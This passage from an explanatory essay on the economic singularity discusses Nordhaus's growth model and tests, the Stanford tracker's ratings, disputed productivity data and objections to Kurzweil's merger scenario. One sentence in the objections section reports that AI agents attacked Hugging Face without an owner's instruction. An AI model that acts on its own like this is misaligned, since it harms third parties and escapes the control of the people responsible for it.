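where K is the amount of capital, A is how efficient it is and c is a constant. If people invest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at a rate of sY/K, which equals scA. Since A grows exponentially, so does the growth rate itself.

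Steady exponential progress in computing can therefore produce faster-than-exponential growth in the whole economy. Like the growth Kurzweil claimed for computing, this growth is double exponential and never reaches infinity. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital becomes 10 percent more efficient each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Workers' share of income almost disappears, but their wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80 because the economy grows faster than their share shrinks.

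He then asked whether American data looked like the start of this. If so, productivity should grow faster, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, capital should grow ever faster than output, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Substitution should also be easy enough, and if official statistics were missing better technology, industries outside computing should show unexplained gains.

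Growth speeds up if people spend a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus looked at 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found that shifts in spending instead slowed growth slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. An earlier version of his paper also examined whether the prices of capital goods were falling ever faster, and Futurism reports that only two of the paper's seven tests came out positive.

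The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of Nordhaus's six main tests with newer data, along with some measures of its own.

| What should happen | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
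| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software make up more of capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss large gains outside computing | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus got his long delays by extending trends. Capital's share was rising by a little under half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, the level at which growth in his model takes off. This forecast is crude, and his own model implies that such trends speed up. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson adds that many other economic models of a singularity are possible.

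The Stanford lab rates six of its twelve measures as neutral, four as showing mild evidence and two as showing strong evidence, and it sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because the lab compares recent data with the 2010 level, so a share that was already rising before ChatGPT's release can get a strong rating just by continuing to rise. Haver Analytics, using its own adjusted figures up to early 2026, finds no AI-driven fall in labour's share of income.

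Productivity is the most disputed measure. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022. CSIS suspects that the faster growth came mostly from firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying gains close to zero after removing the effect of heavy investment.

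Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic than his own tracker's results suggest. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that the economy has entered a "harvest phase". He argues that firms first spend years reorganizing around a new technology, and that measured productivity falls before it rises. He may be right, but at 2.4 percent annual growth, output per hour takes 29 years to double. Such growth would be a good recovery from a slow decade, but it is far below Nordhaus's 20 percent.

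Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that such spending makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending shows only what the firms expect, and firms have overbuilt before.

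These tests are not a reliable early warning. Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, but rises without limit when it goes from one to none. If AI did most of each job and people did the rest, the economic statistics could look fairly normal until shortly before machines could do the work alone.

### Objections that gained or lost ground

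Some objections now look weaker. Stross expected machines with the intelligence of "the serving hand", because companies would have no reason to build anything with plans of its own. Companies have since built agents that make their own plans for reaching a goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an owner's instruction. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning had not improved deep learning. That is no longer true, although Anthropic's figures suggest that the improvement is still modest. Epoch's index doesn't show the levelling off that Modis expects, but the early part of an S-curve wouldn't show it either.

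The view that daily life will change gradually now has more support, because productivity growth has so far stayed within its historical range, even with AI systems as capable as those of 2026. Machines may yet help firms reorganize faster, but there is little sign of it in the statistics.

Better language models barely affect the objections to the merger itself. They do not establish that a nanobot can hold its place in a capillary, or that a person would survive having her neurons replaced. AI might help researchers solve the engineering problems sooner, as Altman hopes, but Schneider's chip test would still require a patient.

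However, the order of events has changed, which makes Kurzweil's position harder to defend. He told Vinge's followers that people could keep up with the singularity because they would have merged with machines by then. If Altman and Clark are right, the singularity began before anyone had a brain link that could add to thought, and people must live through at least its first years with the brains they already have.
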